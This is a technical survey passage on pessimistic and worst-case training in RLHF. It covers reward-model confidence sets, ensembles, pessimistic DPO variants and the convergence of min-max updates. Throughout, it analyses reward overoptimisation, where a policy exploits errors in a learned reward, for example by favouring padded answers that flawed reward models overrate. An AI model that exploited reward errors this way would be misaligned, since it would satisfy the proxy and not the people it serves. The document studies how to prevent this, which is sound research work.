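C(π) = E_x[ Σ_y π(y|x)²/π_data(y|x) ]

A policy that always gives one response, which has probability q in the data, has a coefficient of 1/q. As with the mean-square ball earlier, if two reward functions differ by a root-mean-square error of e on the data, their returns for π differ by at most e√C(π). Now let R contain every reward function within a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from r̂. Suppose one good response makes up 20% of the data and one bad response makes up a millionth of it. The worst-case policy has a return at most 0.2 × √5 ≈ 0.45 below that of a policy that always gives the good response. But r̂ may overrate the bad response by 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, so ordinary training on r̂ may produce a policy that always gives it.

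The mixed objective keeps only part of this advantage. Write M(π) for its value, λP(π) + (1 − λ)W(π), where P(π) is again the nominal return. The same two steps give, for a policy π̂ that maximises M,

J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ J_r*(π) − M(π) + λ( P(π̂) − W(π̂) )

The last term is the gap between the trained policy's nominal and worst-case returns, so the bound again depends on which policy training produces. This term disappears if r* also lies in the smaller set R_λ.

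### A confidence ellipsoid for the reward

The argument assumes that R contains r*. Statistics can supply a set that does so with high probability, if the reward has a simple enough form. The standard result is due to Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*. They assume that

- the true reward is linear, r*(x,y) = θ*·z(x,y), in d known features whose vector has length at most L,
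- θ* has length at most B, and its entries add up to zero,
- people choose between responses according to the Bradley-Terry model, independently from one comparison to the next,
- the designer knows the distribution of prompts.

Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate from n comparisons, and let A be the average of the outer products of the feature differences (z⁺ − z⁻), plus ν times the identity matrix. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

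(θ* − θ̂)ᵀ A (θ* − θ̂) ≤ f², where f = C₀ √( (d + log(1/δ))/(γ²n) + νB² )

Here C₀ is a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form the ellipsoid introduced earlier, and its radius now comes from the theorem.

The proof uses the fact that the likelihood curves by at least γ around the true parameters, so a large error would make the fit noticeably worse. Randomness in the annotators' choices shifts the slope of the likelihood by about √(d/n). The error can therefore be at most about √(d/n)/γ. The curvature γ is the smallest slope of the logistic function over the possible reward differences, which is 1/(2 + e^(2LB) + e^(−2LB)). (The lemma has LB in place of 2LB, but its proof uses 2LB, because two rewards between −LB and LB can differ by that much.) If LB = 1, 1/γ is about 10, and if LB = 3, it is about 400. It grows because nearly everybody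 picks a response that is far better than the other, so the comparison gives little information about how much better it is.

With z̄_π for the average features of a policy's responses, and v for any fixed vector subtracted from all features, the worst-case policy satisfies

J_r*(π) − J_r*(π̂) ≤ 2f √( (z̄_π − v)ᵀ A⁻¹ (z̄_π − v) )

The square root is the ellipsoid's uncertainty measure from earlier, used here as the coverage factor. The factor of 2 is there because θ* and the worst-case parameters can be on opposite sides of the ellipsoid. For a fixed coverage factor, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Zhu and colleagues prove that no other method can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor across all problems with a given coverage.

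They also give a case in which ordinary training fails however much data it gets:

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| 2 | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| 3 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| 4 | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

All but one of the comparisons are between responses 1 and 2, and the other is between 2 and 3. With probability 27%, the annotator picks 2 over 3. The estimate then overvalues the first feature, and the trained policy gives response 1 or 2 instead of 4, for a loss of at least 1. More comparisons between 1 and 2 don't correct this, because both have the first feature, so the expected loss stays above 0.1 for every n.

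The worst-case policy avoids the mistake because a single comparison leaves the value of the first feature so uncertain that responses 1 and 2 receive a penalty that doesn't shrink with n. Response 4's penalty is small even though nobody rated it, because it differs from response 3 only in the second feature, which n − 1 comparisons measured. Inferring the value of an unrated response this way depends entirely on the reward being linear in the chosen features.

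The bound is loose at the scale of a language model. With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and rewards between −1 and 1, √(d/(γ²n)) is about 1.9, while the largest possible loss is 2. The bound multiplies this term by 2C₀ and by the coverage factor. The coverage factor is at most 1 in one favourable case, where the policy's responses differ from the baseline v, on average, exactly as preferred responses differ from rejected ones. (If the penalty were computed separately for each response, as under a response-level minimum, the average factor could be as high as √d, or 64.) So the theorem shows how the loss scales with data and coverage, but it can't guarantee that a particular model's loss is small.

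For a reward that isn't linear in its parameters, such as a neural network trained in full, Zhu and colleagues prove a weaker version of the guarantee. The set's radius has an extra term that depends on the curvature of the reward function and doesn't vanish as n grows. They leave open how to remove this term.

The guarantees also depend on what is assumed about annotators. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, let an annotator's reliability depend on background information such as age or education. Reliability multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and a negative value means the annotator tends to pick the worse response. Estimating reliability and reward together makes the problem non-convex, and their convergence theorem needs a starting point close to the truth. The resulting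 confidence intervals allow for unreliable annotators. They use these intervals in best-of-n sampling, keeping the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimate. The expected loss of this rule again shrinks as 1/√n.

### The constant that comparisons can't reveal

Comparisons depend only on reward differences at the same prompt, so adding any function c(x) of the prompt to a reward function leaves its predictions unchanged. If R contained every reward function consistent with the data, it would include r* + c for arbitrarily low c, and every policy's worst-case return would be minus infinity. Limiting rewards to a fixed range avoids this, but the answer then depends on an arbitrary choice of range.

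With an ensemble, the constant can silently switch a member off. In this example, models 1 and 2 overrate a padded answer and model 3 doesn't:

| | Short answer | Padded answer |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Model 2 | 0.9 | 1.6 |
| Model 3 | 1.1 | −0.5 |
| Model 3 with 5 added | 6.1 | 4.5 |

The lowest scores are 0.9 for the short answer and −0.5 for the padded one, so the short answer has the higher minimum. Adding 5 to every score from model 3 changes the lowest scores to 0.9 and 1.6, so the padded answer now has the higher minimum. Model 3 fits the comparisons just as well as before, but its scores are never the lowest, so the only model that scores the padded answer below the short one no longer affects the result.

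### Measuring gains over the reference policy

The repair is to judge a policy by how much it gains over the reference policy under each reward function:

G_r(π) = J_r(π) − J_r(π_ref)

Any constant c(x) adds the same amount to both returns and cancels. The objective becomes

max over π of min over r in R of G_r(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

This has a useful consequence. The reference policy gains exactly 0 over itself under every r, and its KL penalty is 0, so the best policy π̂ scores at least 0. If R contains r*, up to a constant for each prompt, then

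J_r*(π̂) − J_r*(π_ref) ≥ min over r in R of G_r(π̂) ≥ β KL(π̂‖π_ref) ≥ 0

The trained policy π̂ is therefore no worse than the reference policy under the true reward, and the further it has moved from the reference policy, the more it must have gained. The proof holds for any policy with a non-negative score, not only the best one, so the guarantee survives stopping training early if the final score meets that condition.

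The guarantee holds only if the minimum is taken at the policy level. If the reference policy in the example gives each answer half the time, subtracting its average reward leaves the short and padded answers with scores of −0.4 and 0.4 under model 1, −0.35 and 0.35 under model 2, and 0.8 and −0.8 under model 3 (with or without the added 5). No change to the policy improves it under all three models, so the policy-level optimum is the reference itself. The response-level minimum is −0.4 for the short answer and −0.8 for the padded one, so a policy optimised against it always gives the short answer, which would be 0.4 worse than the reference if model 1 were right.

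With this repair, one faulty reward model can no longer pull the policy towards a bad response, but it can keep the policy at the reference by blocking every improvement. In the earlier example, one of five reward models scores a worthless response at 20, and minimising regret led to a policy that gives that response 95% of the time. If rewards are instead measured relative to a reference policy that gives the response half the time, the worst-case policy also gives it half the time.

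The vector v in the bound of Zhu and colleagues serves the same purpose. In their example, two responses have features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them gives no information about the first feature, so the uncertainty about either response alone grows without limit as ν goes to zero. Setting v = (1, 0) removes the shared feature, and the coverage factor is then at most 1. They suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as v. If v is instead the average feature vector of the reference policy, the right-hand side of their bound is zero when π is the reference policy, which again gives the guarantee of doing no worse than the reference policy.

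### A supervised loss in place of the opponent

Finding the worst reward function at every step of training is expensive, and for a neural network nobody can search an exact confidence set. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, found a way to do without the search. They start from

max over π of min over r of { η[ J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) − β KL(π‖π_ref) ] + ℓ(r) }

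Here π_base is a baseline policy and ℓ(r) is the Bradley-Terry loss of r on the comparisons. The opponent may use any reward function in the class, but the objective penalises those that fit the data badly, and η controls how strongly. The set therefore has no sharp boundary.

If the order of play doesn't matter, the policy can respond to r, and its best response has the exact solution used throughout RLHF. That leaves the opponent minimising

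η E_x[ β log Z_r(x) − E_(y∼π_base) r(x,y) ] + ℓ(r)

Now write r in terms of its own optimal policy, r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z_r(x). The terms with Z_r cancel, both here and inside ℓ, where only differences matter. Up to a constant, what remains is

ηβ E_(y∼π_base)[ −log π_r(y|x) ] + ℓ( β log(π_r/π_ref) )

The right-hand term is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), the best-known direct alignment method. The left-hand term is the ordinary supervised loss on responses from the baseline. Liu and colleagues use the dataset's preferred responses as the baseline, so their method, regularised preference optimisation (RPO), amounts to DPO plus training the model to imitate those responses. Developers already combined the two as a heuristic.

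For example, a prompt might have three responses, worth 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data might consist of a single comparison, which the first response won against the second. The DPO loss is lowest when the second response has probability zero, however the remaining probability is split between the other two. A policy that gives the worthless third response half the time is therefore optimal. Adding the supervised term breaks the tie in favour of the policy that always gives the first response.

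The guarantee has the expected form. With N comparisons, rewards between 0 and R_max and suitable η and β, the loss to any policy π is at most a constant times

[ (1 + e^(R_max))² (K(π)² + 1) ι + KL(π‖π_ref) ] / √N

where ι grows slowly with the size of the reward class, and K(π) is a coverage coefficient. It is the largest ratio, over all reward functions in the class, between the error in how much π gains over the baseline and the root-mean-square error in reward differences on the data. Only the coverage of π matters, relative to the baseline. But the exponential factor is about 14 for R_max = 1 and 22,000 for R_max = 5. Swapping the order of play also requires the reward class to behave like a convex set. Linear rewards do. The average of two neural networks is generally not a network of the same shape, so for actual language models the supervised loss has a motivation from the theory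 and no proof.

### Pessimistic versions of direct preference optimisation

Two methods from 2026 apply a response-level minimum to policies trained with DPO. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, split the comparisons into m separate parts and train one policy π_i on each. Every policy has an implicit reward, β log(π_i/π_ref). For each prompt they subtract the average implicit reward of the responses in the other parts of the data, which fixes the zero points, and then take the lowest member. The exact solution turns this into a rule for combining the policies:

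π(y|x) is proportional to min over i of π_i(y|x) exp(−ζ_i(x))

where βζ_i(x) is the average they subtract. To sample from this they draw a response from one member and accept it with a probability that depends on how much less likely the other members find it. Sampling slows down on prompts where the members disagree.

They prove that the loss to any policy π shrinks as √(C(π)/N), with the same coverage coefficient C(π) as before. They calculate that RPO needs a number of comparisons proportional to the fourth power of C(π), which looks too pessimistic. If both responses in each pair are drawn independently from π_data and the baseline is also π_data, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives K(π) ≤ √C(π), so the number of comparisons the RPO bound requires grows with the square of C(π). They also list not needing to know π_data as an advantage of their method, but RPO's supervised loss needs only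 samples of preferred responses, which are in the dataset.

The theorem covers a finite table of prompts and responses. It requires about 3.5 log(|X||Y|²/δ) members, where |X| and |Y| are the numbers of prompts and responses. With 8 of each and δ = 0.05, that is 33. For texts of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, it is more than 7,000, and the bound itself grows in proportion to |Y|. The subtraction also needs held-out responses to the same prompt, which a new prompt doesn't have. The theorem therefore can't explain the encouraging experimental results. With two or three members, the method beat the starting model in 76% of comparisons for a Llama model and 87% for Mistral, compared with 70% and 72% for DPO with the supervised loss.

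Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, give each response an interval of width κ(x,y) on either side of its estimated reward. The worst case subtracts κ, so the robust policy is the DPO policy multiplied by exp(−κ/β) and rescaled, with no retraining. They get κ from a graph in which the responses to a prompt are nodes and N_ij, the number of comparisons between responses i and j, is the weight of the edge between them. The graph Laplacian is the matrix 𝓛 for which

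uᵀ𝓛u = Σ_(i<j) N_ij (u_i − u_j)²

𝓛 plays the role of nA in the ellipsoid. When the rewards for each prompt are normalised to sum to zero, a response's width κ is a constant times the square root of its diagonal entry in the pseudo-inverse of 𝓛.

That normalisation amounts to using a uniform policy as the baseline, which can obscure differences in uncertainty. Suppose annotators compared a with b 100 times and b with c once. The square roots for a, b and c are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.67, so the penalty on c is only about twice that on a. The baseline averages all three rewards, so uncertainty about c also raises the values for a and b. With a reference policy that splits evenly between a and b as the baseline, the values are 0.05, 0.05 and 1.0, and the penalty on c is twenty times that on a.

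The theorem also requires a connected graph. Preference datasets for language models usually have one comparison per prompt, which leaves every other possible response unconnected, with infinite uncertainty. Ahmed and colleagues therefore used a different score for their language-model test, based on the probabilities of the two responses. Accuracy on held-out preferences stayed at 58%. In a grid world, where the theory applies more directly, the robust policy achieved 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often.

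### When the set misses the true reward

Developers usually check a reward model by its error on held-out comparisons. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) proves that this isn't enough. For a fixed data distribution that covers everything, a sufficiently low error does guarantee low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error leads to a policy with high regret. Regularising the policy towards a reference doesn't generally prevent this.

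The guarantee depends on how well the data cover the possible responses, which the coverage coefficient measures. If every response has a probability of at least q in the data, a root-mean-square error of e limits the error on any response to e/√q, and the regret to twice that. With e = 0.1 and q = 1%, the regret is at most 2. With q = one in a million, the limit is 200, which is too large to be useful for most rewards.

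The negative result concerns sets that are too small, so it doesn't contradict the guarantee for worst-case policies, which holds if R contains every reward function with that error on the data. Such a set has to include functions that are very wrong about rare responses. A handful of neural networks trained on the same comparisons won't include these functions unless the networks happen to extrapolate in very different ways.

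Errors that all members share are harder to deal with, because they put r* outside the hull of R. Suppose a padded answer has a true reward of 0 and a short one has 1.2, but five reward models score the padded answer between 2 and 3 and the short one between 1 and 1.5. The worst-case policy always gives the padded answer, so its supposed lower bound is 2 while its true return is 0. Subtracting the reference policy's return doesn't help, since all five models score the padded answer higher than the short one. Experiments are needed to find out how often reward models share errors in practice.

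More data can make the set less likely to contain r*. If the annotators like padding, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to their reward, and the confidence ellipsoid shrinks around it as 1/√n. The ellipsoid may be wide enough to include r* when there are few comparisons, but it will exclude r* when there are many. Splitting the data between members, as Barla and colleagues do, makes their random errors independent but leaves the annotators' bias in every part.

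A set can also contain the true reward on the training distribution but not on the responses the trained policy produces. Held-out comparisons come from the same distribution as the training data, so they can confirm that the set contains r* on similar responses, but they can't distinguish between two reward functions that agree there and differ elsewhere. The ellipsoid handles this by assuming that the same features and weights apply everywhere, and an ensemble by assuming that its members disagree where they lack data. Neither assumption can be tested on the original dataset, so a designer who wants to check has to sample responses from the trained policy and ask people to judge them.

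## Convergence of noisy gradient updates

The guarantees so far apply to the policy with the highest worst-case return. Training has to find that policy through stochastic updates, which is harder than with a single reward function because the worst reward function changes as the policy changes.

### A kink at the optimum

Suppose a policy chooses between two responses, a and b. Reward function r₁ gives 1 for a and 0 for b, and r₂ does the reverse. If the policy chooses a with probability p, its returns under r₁ and r₂ are p and 1 − p, so its worst-case return is min(p, 1 − p). This rises with slope 1 until p = ½ and then falls with slope −1, so the best policy is at the kink, where the slope changes sign without passing through zero.

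Danskin's theorem gives the gradient of such a minimum. Where one member of the ensemble has the lowest return, the gradient of the worst-case return is the gradient of that member's return, because a small change in the policy doesn't change which member is lowest. Where several members tie, there is no single gradient, but every weighted average of the tied members' gradients is a supergradient, the slope of a line that touches the curve there and is nowhere below it. In the example, the supergradients at p = ½ are all the numbers from −1 to 1. They include zero, which confirms that the maximum is at p = ½.

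This suggests a simple training method that repeatedly finds the member with the lowest return and takes a gradient step on that member's return. With a fixed step size, the method doesn't converge. For example, suppose p starts at 0.43 and the step is 0.1. The return under r₁ is lower, so p rises to 0.53. Now the return under r₂ is lower, so p falls back to 0.43, and the cycle repeats. From any starting point, p ends up moving back and forth within one step of ½. This happens because the gradient has size 1 however close p is to ½, so the updates don't shrink as they would near the maximum of a smooth objective.

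Shrinking the steps removes the oscillation. If update number t has length 0.1/√t, p is within about 0.01 of ½ after 100 updates and within about 0.001 after 10,000. But the steps can't shrink too fast. Steps of 0.1/t² add up to only about 0.16, so a policy that starts at p = 0.1 would never reach ½.

A KL penalty doesn't remove the kink. If π_ref gives both responses equally often, the penalty has zero slope at p = ½, so the slope of the whole objective still jumps from 1 to −1 there.

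### The lowest of several noisy estimates

Nobody can calculate a language model's exact return, so training estimates it from a batch of sampled responses. The average reward over the batch under each reward function is an unbiased estimate of the model's return under that function. The lowest of these averages is a biased estimate of the lowest return, because taking the minimum favours reward functions whose estimates happen to be too low.

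Suppose two members have the same true return, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s. The lower of two numbers is their average minus half the distance between them. That distance is 2s/√π on average, so the minimum is on average s/√π, or about 0.56s, below the true return. With five such members, it is about 1.16s below.

Members usually score the same responses, so their errors are correlated. With a correlation of ρ, the bias for two members is 0.56s√(1 − ρ), which is 0.18s at ρ = 0.9. In the two-response example, the correlation is −1, because each extra copy of response a in the batch raises one average and lowers the other. For an even split and a batch of 64 responses, s is 0.0625, and the expected minimum is 0.45 instead of 0.5.

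This bias changes what the training objective measures. With one response per batch, the expected lowest average is the response-level minimum, and it approaches the policy-level minimum as the batch grows. In the three-response example, the third response, c, earns 0.4 under both reward functions. The even split of a and b has a policy-level worst case of 0.5, but its expected lowest batch average is above 0.4 only if the batch contains at least 16 responses. A developer who compared policies by their lowest average on smaller batches would choose to always give c, as they would if they used the response-level minimum.

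A batch can also select the wrong member to train on. At p = 0.55, the return is lower under r₂, but a batch of 64 responses selects r₁ about 21% of the time, and the update then moves p further from ½. In the symmetric example, this only slows training. If one member's return changes twice as fast as the other's, however, the updates cancel where the batch selects that member a third of the time, which is not where the two returns are equal. Larger batches reduce this error, but smaller steps don't.

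Smoothing the minimum or maximum removes the kink but may leave the estimate biased. For example, Wang and colleagues' regret method estimates the smooth maximum as a ratio of two noisy averages, which is generally biased in small batches.

A cleaner solution gives the opponent a weight wᵢ on each ensemble member and changes the weights gradually. While the weights are fixed, Σ wᵢrᵢ is an ordinary reward, so the usual policy-gradient estimate is unbiased. Each member's batch average is also an unbiased estimate of how the payoff changes with that member's weight. No step takes the minimum of noisy estimates. Most of the theorems below assume unbiased updates, so they don't cover a method that selects the lowest member in each batch.

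The response-level minimum avoids this problem because it acts as a single fixed reward, so its return has no kink. The same is true of the mean, the variance penalty and the response-level version of the mixed objective. Any convergence result for RLHF with one reward model therefore applies to these methods too, though they optimise a different objective.

### The average policy and the last policy

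The theory is most complete for tabular problems, where the policy has a separate probability for every action in every state. The classical method is multiplicative weights. In each round, the learner finds the policy π_t that maximises the return under the current weighted reward. The opponent then multiplies each weight wᵢ by exp(−ηJᵢ(π_t)) and rescales the weights to add up to one, which shifts weight towards members with low returns. Here Jᵢ is the return under member i and η is a step size.

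Let v be the highest possible worst-case return, and suppose all rewards are between 0 and 1. For m members and T rounds with a suitable η,

v ≤ (1/T) Σ_t Σᵢ w_(t,i) Jᵢ(π_t) ≤ minᵢ (1/T) Σ_t Jᵢ(π_t) + √( log m / (2T) )

The left inequality holds because π_t is the best policy for the weights in round t, so it earns at least as much as the worst-case optimal policy, which earns at least v under any weights. The right inequality is the standard guarantee for multiplicative weights that, over the whole run, the opponent does almost as well as it would have by always choosing the best single member. The minimum on the right-hand side is the worst-case return of the average policy, so that policy is within √(log m/(2T)) of the optimum. For five members and an error of 0.01, this takes about 8,000 rounds, each of which requires solving a complete reinforcement-learning problem.

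Umar Syed and Robert Schapire used this approach in 2007 for apprenticeship learning, in which a system learns from an expert's demonstrations. They assumed that the unknown reward was a weighted sum of known features and looked for a policy that compared well with the expert under the least favourable weights. This is close to measuring gains over a reference policy, here the expert's.

The guarantee doesn't cover the last policy, which can perform very badly. In the two-response example, the best policy for any uneven weights either always gives a or always gives b. Each of these policies has a worst-case return of 0, even though their average approaches the even split.

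To use the average policy, a developer has to keep every policy from training and draw one at random. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object to the memory this needs and to a guarantee that holds only on average over the random draw. The second objection is strongest if the developer draws once and deploys that policy to everyone. If the system draws again for each prompt, users as a group receive the average policy. But storing thousands of language models is still impractical, and averaging their parameters doesn't generally average their response probabilities.

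Solving a full problem in every round is also too expensive, so practical methods take one gradient step for the policy and one for the weights. In the two-response example, let w be the weight on r₁, and write x = p − ½ and y = w − ½. The payoff is then ½ + 2xy. With a step size of α, the updates are

x ← x + 2αy, y ← y − 2αx

The policy shifts towards the reward with more weight, and the weight then shifts away from the reward that the policy favours. The pair (x, y) circles the solution at (0, 0), and each update multiplies its distance from the solution by √(1 + 4α²). At α = 0.1, the distance grows by about 2% per update. An initial distance of 0.01 reaches 0.5 after about 200 updates, and the policy and the weights reach their limits of 0 and 1.

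*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) uses a general version of this calculation to motivate "optimistic" updates. A simple form replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which extrapolates the latest change in the gradient one step ahead. In the example with α = 0.1, the distance then shrinks by about 2% per update instead of growing by 2%.

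A KL penalty also helps, because it pulls the policy back towards π_ref and damps the rotation. With an even-handed reference policy, the first update becomes approximately x ← x + α(2y − 4βx) near the solution. The error eventually shrinks if α < β and grows if α > β, so the last policy can converge under ordinary updates, but only with small steps. At β = 0.05, the best step size is 0.025, and halving the error takes about 550 updates.

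### Guarantees for the last policy

Most recent work on the last policy concerns constrained problems, in which the designer maximises one return while keeping others above a threshold b. With an ensemble, the designer could maximise the nominal return and require every member's return to be at least b, which is the alternative to the mixed objective suggested earlier. The usual way to solve such a problem is to find the saddle point of

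J_r̂(π) − β KL(π‖π_ref) + Σᵢ λᵢ( Jᵢ(π) − b )

Each multiplier λᵢ is at least zero. It rises while the policy violates constraint i and falls while the policy satisfies it. The multipliers play the same role as the opponent's weights, but they don't have to add up to one and could grow without limit. The theorems therefore assume Slater's condition, that some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. The worst-case game doesn't need this condition because its weights are bounded.

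Li and colleagues prove that optimistic updates converge for RLHF with a KL penalty. They measure error as the KL divergence between the optimal and current policies plus the squared error in the multipliers. If the policy's response probabilities are unrestricted and the updates use exact expectations, a bound on this error is multiplied by a constant ρ < 1 with each update. The theorem also requires π_ref to give every response a probability of at least p_min. For 100-token responses from a vocabulary of 50,000, p_min is at most about 10⁻⁴⁷⁰.

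For a policy with parameters, such as a neural network, the guarantee is weaker. The last policy converges to a neighbourhood of the optimum whose size is the error per update multiplied by up to 2/(1 − ρ), which is 2,000 at ρ = 0.999. Li and colleagues say that large enough batches can make the error per update arbitrarily small, but this is true only of the error from sampling noise. Their method uses natural-gradient steps, which measure the size of an update by how much it changes the policy's probabilities instead of its parameters. They show that these steps reproduce the theorem's exact updates for a tabular policy. For a neural network, the steps generally don't reproduce them, whatever the batch size, because changing the probability of one response also changes others.

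Their small demonstration also depends on the step size. It has two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0. The constraint limits the first response's probability to at most 0.3, which is exactly its probability under the reference policy, so the reference policy is the solution. With β = 0.05 and steps of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, the ordinary method diverges while the optimistic one converges. However, linearising the updates near the solution shows that ordinary simultaneous updates also converge there if both steps are below β/(0.3 × 0.7), or about 0.24. They converge even at 0.6 if the policy is updated first and the new policy is then used to update the multiplier, which is the order in Li and colleagues' general description of these methods.

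They also trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to be helpful subject to a safety constraint, with step sizes deliberately large enough to make the ordinary method unstable. The optimistic version met the constraint and scored higher on both helpfulness and safety. The scores came from the same two models that supplied the training signal, so they can't be used to detect overoptimisation. The implementation extrapolates only the multiplier's gradient and leaves the policy update as ordinary PPO, so the experiment tests a simpler method than the theorem covers.

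### Optimising the weights instead of the policy

With the KL penalty, the worst case still has a kink as a function of the policy, but the problem becomes smooth when written in terms of the opponent's weights w. As shown earlier, the penalty reduces the problem to minimising the convex function D(w) = β E_x[log Z_w(x)], which is the value, including the penalty, of the best policy for those weights, π_w. Because π_w is unique, Danskin's theorem implies that D is differentiable everywhere, and the i-th entry of its gradient is Jᵢ(π_w). The opponent can then follow the gradient downhill by moving weight from members with high returns to members with low ones.

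The smoothness depends on β. In the two-response example, the exact solution gives p = σ((2w − 1)/β), where w is the weight on r₁ and should equal ½. At β = 0.1, a weight of 0.51 gives p = 0.55, close to the even split, but at β = 0.01 it gives p = 0.88. Training therefore has to find the weights more precisely when the penalty is smaller.

Lu and colleagues build on this idea for constrained MDPs, using an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. Their method alternates between improving the policy for the current multipliers and adjusting the multipliers. It then goes back to the starting policy and trains it with the final multipliers. For an ensemble, this would mean finding the m weights first and then running ordinary RLHF on the weighted reward, so the developer would need to deploy only one policy.

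Let ε be the error allowed in both the return and the constraints. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of policy updates depends on how many the method makes between changes to the multipliers:

| Policy updates per change of multipliers | Total updates | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/ε^3.5 | 3,200 |
| 2 | 1/ε^2.75 | 560 |
| 3 | 1/ε^2.375 | 240 |
| Enough to nearly solve each problem | 1/ε² | 100 |

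The results in the first three rows require a good initial policy, which the method gets by nearly solving the first problem. The policy then stays close to its moving target because each change in the multipliers is small. Without a good initial policy, the bound for one update at a time is 1/ε⁵.

Earlier results often required every state to have some chance of being the starting state, but Lu and colleagues do not need this. In RLHF the condition holds anyway, since the starting state is the prompt and training only uses prompts that can occur. RLHF is also easier because the KL penalty is part of the objective, so β can stay fixed however accurate the solution needs to be. Lu and colleagues want to solve a problem without an entropy bonus, so they have to shrink the bonus they add in proportion to ε, which makes D less smooth.

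The rates assume exact values for every state and action. If the values contain errors, the policy updates converge only to within a margin that depends on the size of those errors. The theorems cover tabular policies and log-linear policies, in which the logarithm of each probability is a linear function of known features, up to a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. They don't cover neural networks whose weights are all trained.

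Estimating values from human feedback adds more noise. In *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Kline and Wei (2026) use no reward models. Instead, they ask people to compare pairs of interactions for helpfulness and for harmlessness, then estimate the difference in value by inverting the assumed choice model. They also ask whether a single interaction is acceptable, because comparisons alone can't show whether the policy meets an absolute threshold.

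For policies with a separate parameter for every state and action, they claim global convergence at rates polynomial in the number of policy updates, the length of the interactions and the number of questions people are asked. But inverting the choice model magnifies errors when people mostly agree. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an error of one percentage point in the share of people who prefer one interaction changes the estimated difference in reward by about 0.04 when the share is 50%, and by about 0.2 when it is 95%.

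If the worst case has a formula, there is no need to train an opponent. Liu and colleagues give a convergence bound for their set of rewards correlated with a proxy. It is of order 1/T + 1/N + n^(−1/4), where T is the number of updates, N is the batch size, and n is the number of samples used to estimate how often the policy visits each state and action.

### Groups of people and log-linear policies

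In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) divide preference comparisons into groups, for example by the annotators' country, and minimise the highest DPO loss of any group. They prove convergence for updates that each use one sampled comparison. Their method is unrelated to group relative policy optimisation, which is also abbreviated GRPO.

Each update samples a group g with probability N_g/N, its share of the data, and then one comparison from that group. It multiplies the group's weight by exp(η N/N_g × loss), rescales all the weights to add up to one, and takes a gradient step on the loss scaled by the group's new weight and N/N_g. The factor N/N_g keeps the updates unbiased by correcting for how much less often small groups are sampled.

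The theorem assumes that the loss is non-negative, bounded and convex in the parameters, with bounded slope, and that the parameters lie in a bounded convex set. After T updates, the expected highest group loss under the average parameters exceeds the lowest possible value by at most a constant times 1/√T. The DPO loss is convex for a log-linear policy, because it is then −log σ of a linear function of the parameters. In practice, using a log-linear policy means training only the last layer of a language model.

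Averaging takes little computation here, because a program can update the average of the parameter vectors as it trains. Convexity ensures that the loss of this average is no higher than the average loss of the individual vectors. However, the published algorithm returns the last parameters, which the theorem doesn't cover.

This set of groups differs from a set of plausible rewards because every group's preferences are right for that group, whereas the designer of an uncertainty set doesn't know which reward is right. Ramesh and colleagues also add the group's identity to the prompt, so a policy that could choose its responses freely for every prompt would serve each group separately, whatever the weights. The weights matter only because a limited policy has to share parameters between groups. When the reward is uncertain, the prompt contains no label for the reward function that applies.

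A group can also have the highest loss without having the lowest return. If a group's members split evenly on every comparison, no policy can bring the group's expected DPO loss below log 2 (about 0.69), whereas a group with consistent preferences can have a loss near zero. The method may therefore put nearly all its weight on the divided group, even though training cannot lower that group's loss any further. Subtracting each group's lowest achievable loss would correct this, just as regret corrects for rewards under which every response scores badly.

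A test on survey questions from five countries used Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter language model, trained with a squared loss in place of the DPO loss. Over five random seeds, the group-robust version had a lower worst-group loss and a higher worst-group accuracy than ordinary training. It gave more weight to the two groups on which the model initially did worst. These results suggest that the weights work as intended for fitting preferences, but the experiment did not measure the reward of the model's own responses.

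### Neural policies

Training all the parameters of a neural network makes the problem non-convex, but the opponent's side remains simple because the payoff is linear in the weights the opponent chooses. Lin, Jin and Jordan (2019) analyse problems of this type in *On Gradient Descent Ascent for Nonconvex-Concave Minimax Problems*. In their version, the player minimises a loss and the opponent maximises it, which is the same game with the signs reversed.

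Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general, so the goal is a stationary point, where no small change in the parameters gives a worthwhile improvement. If the objective is smooth, the gradient is close to zero at such a point, but this may not hold near a kink. For example, |x| has its minimum at zero and a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere else, so a point can be very close to the minimum and still have a gradient of size 1.

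Their solution is to test a smoothed version of the worst-case loss Φ, the Moreau envelope:

Φ_c(x) = min over z of { Φ(z) + (z − x)²/(2c) }

For |x|, this replaces the tip with a small parabola whose gradient is x/c within distance c of zero. A point is then ε-stationary if it is within cε of the minimum. In general, an ε-stationary point is close to a point where some weighted average of the worst members' gradients has size at most ε.

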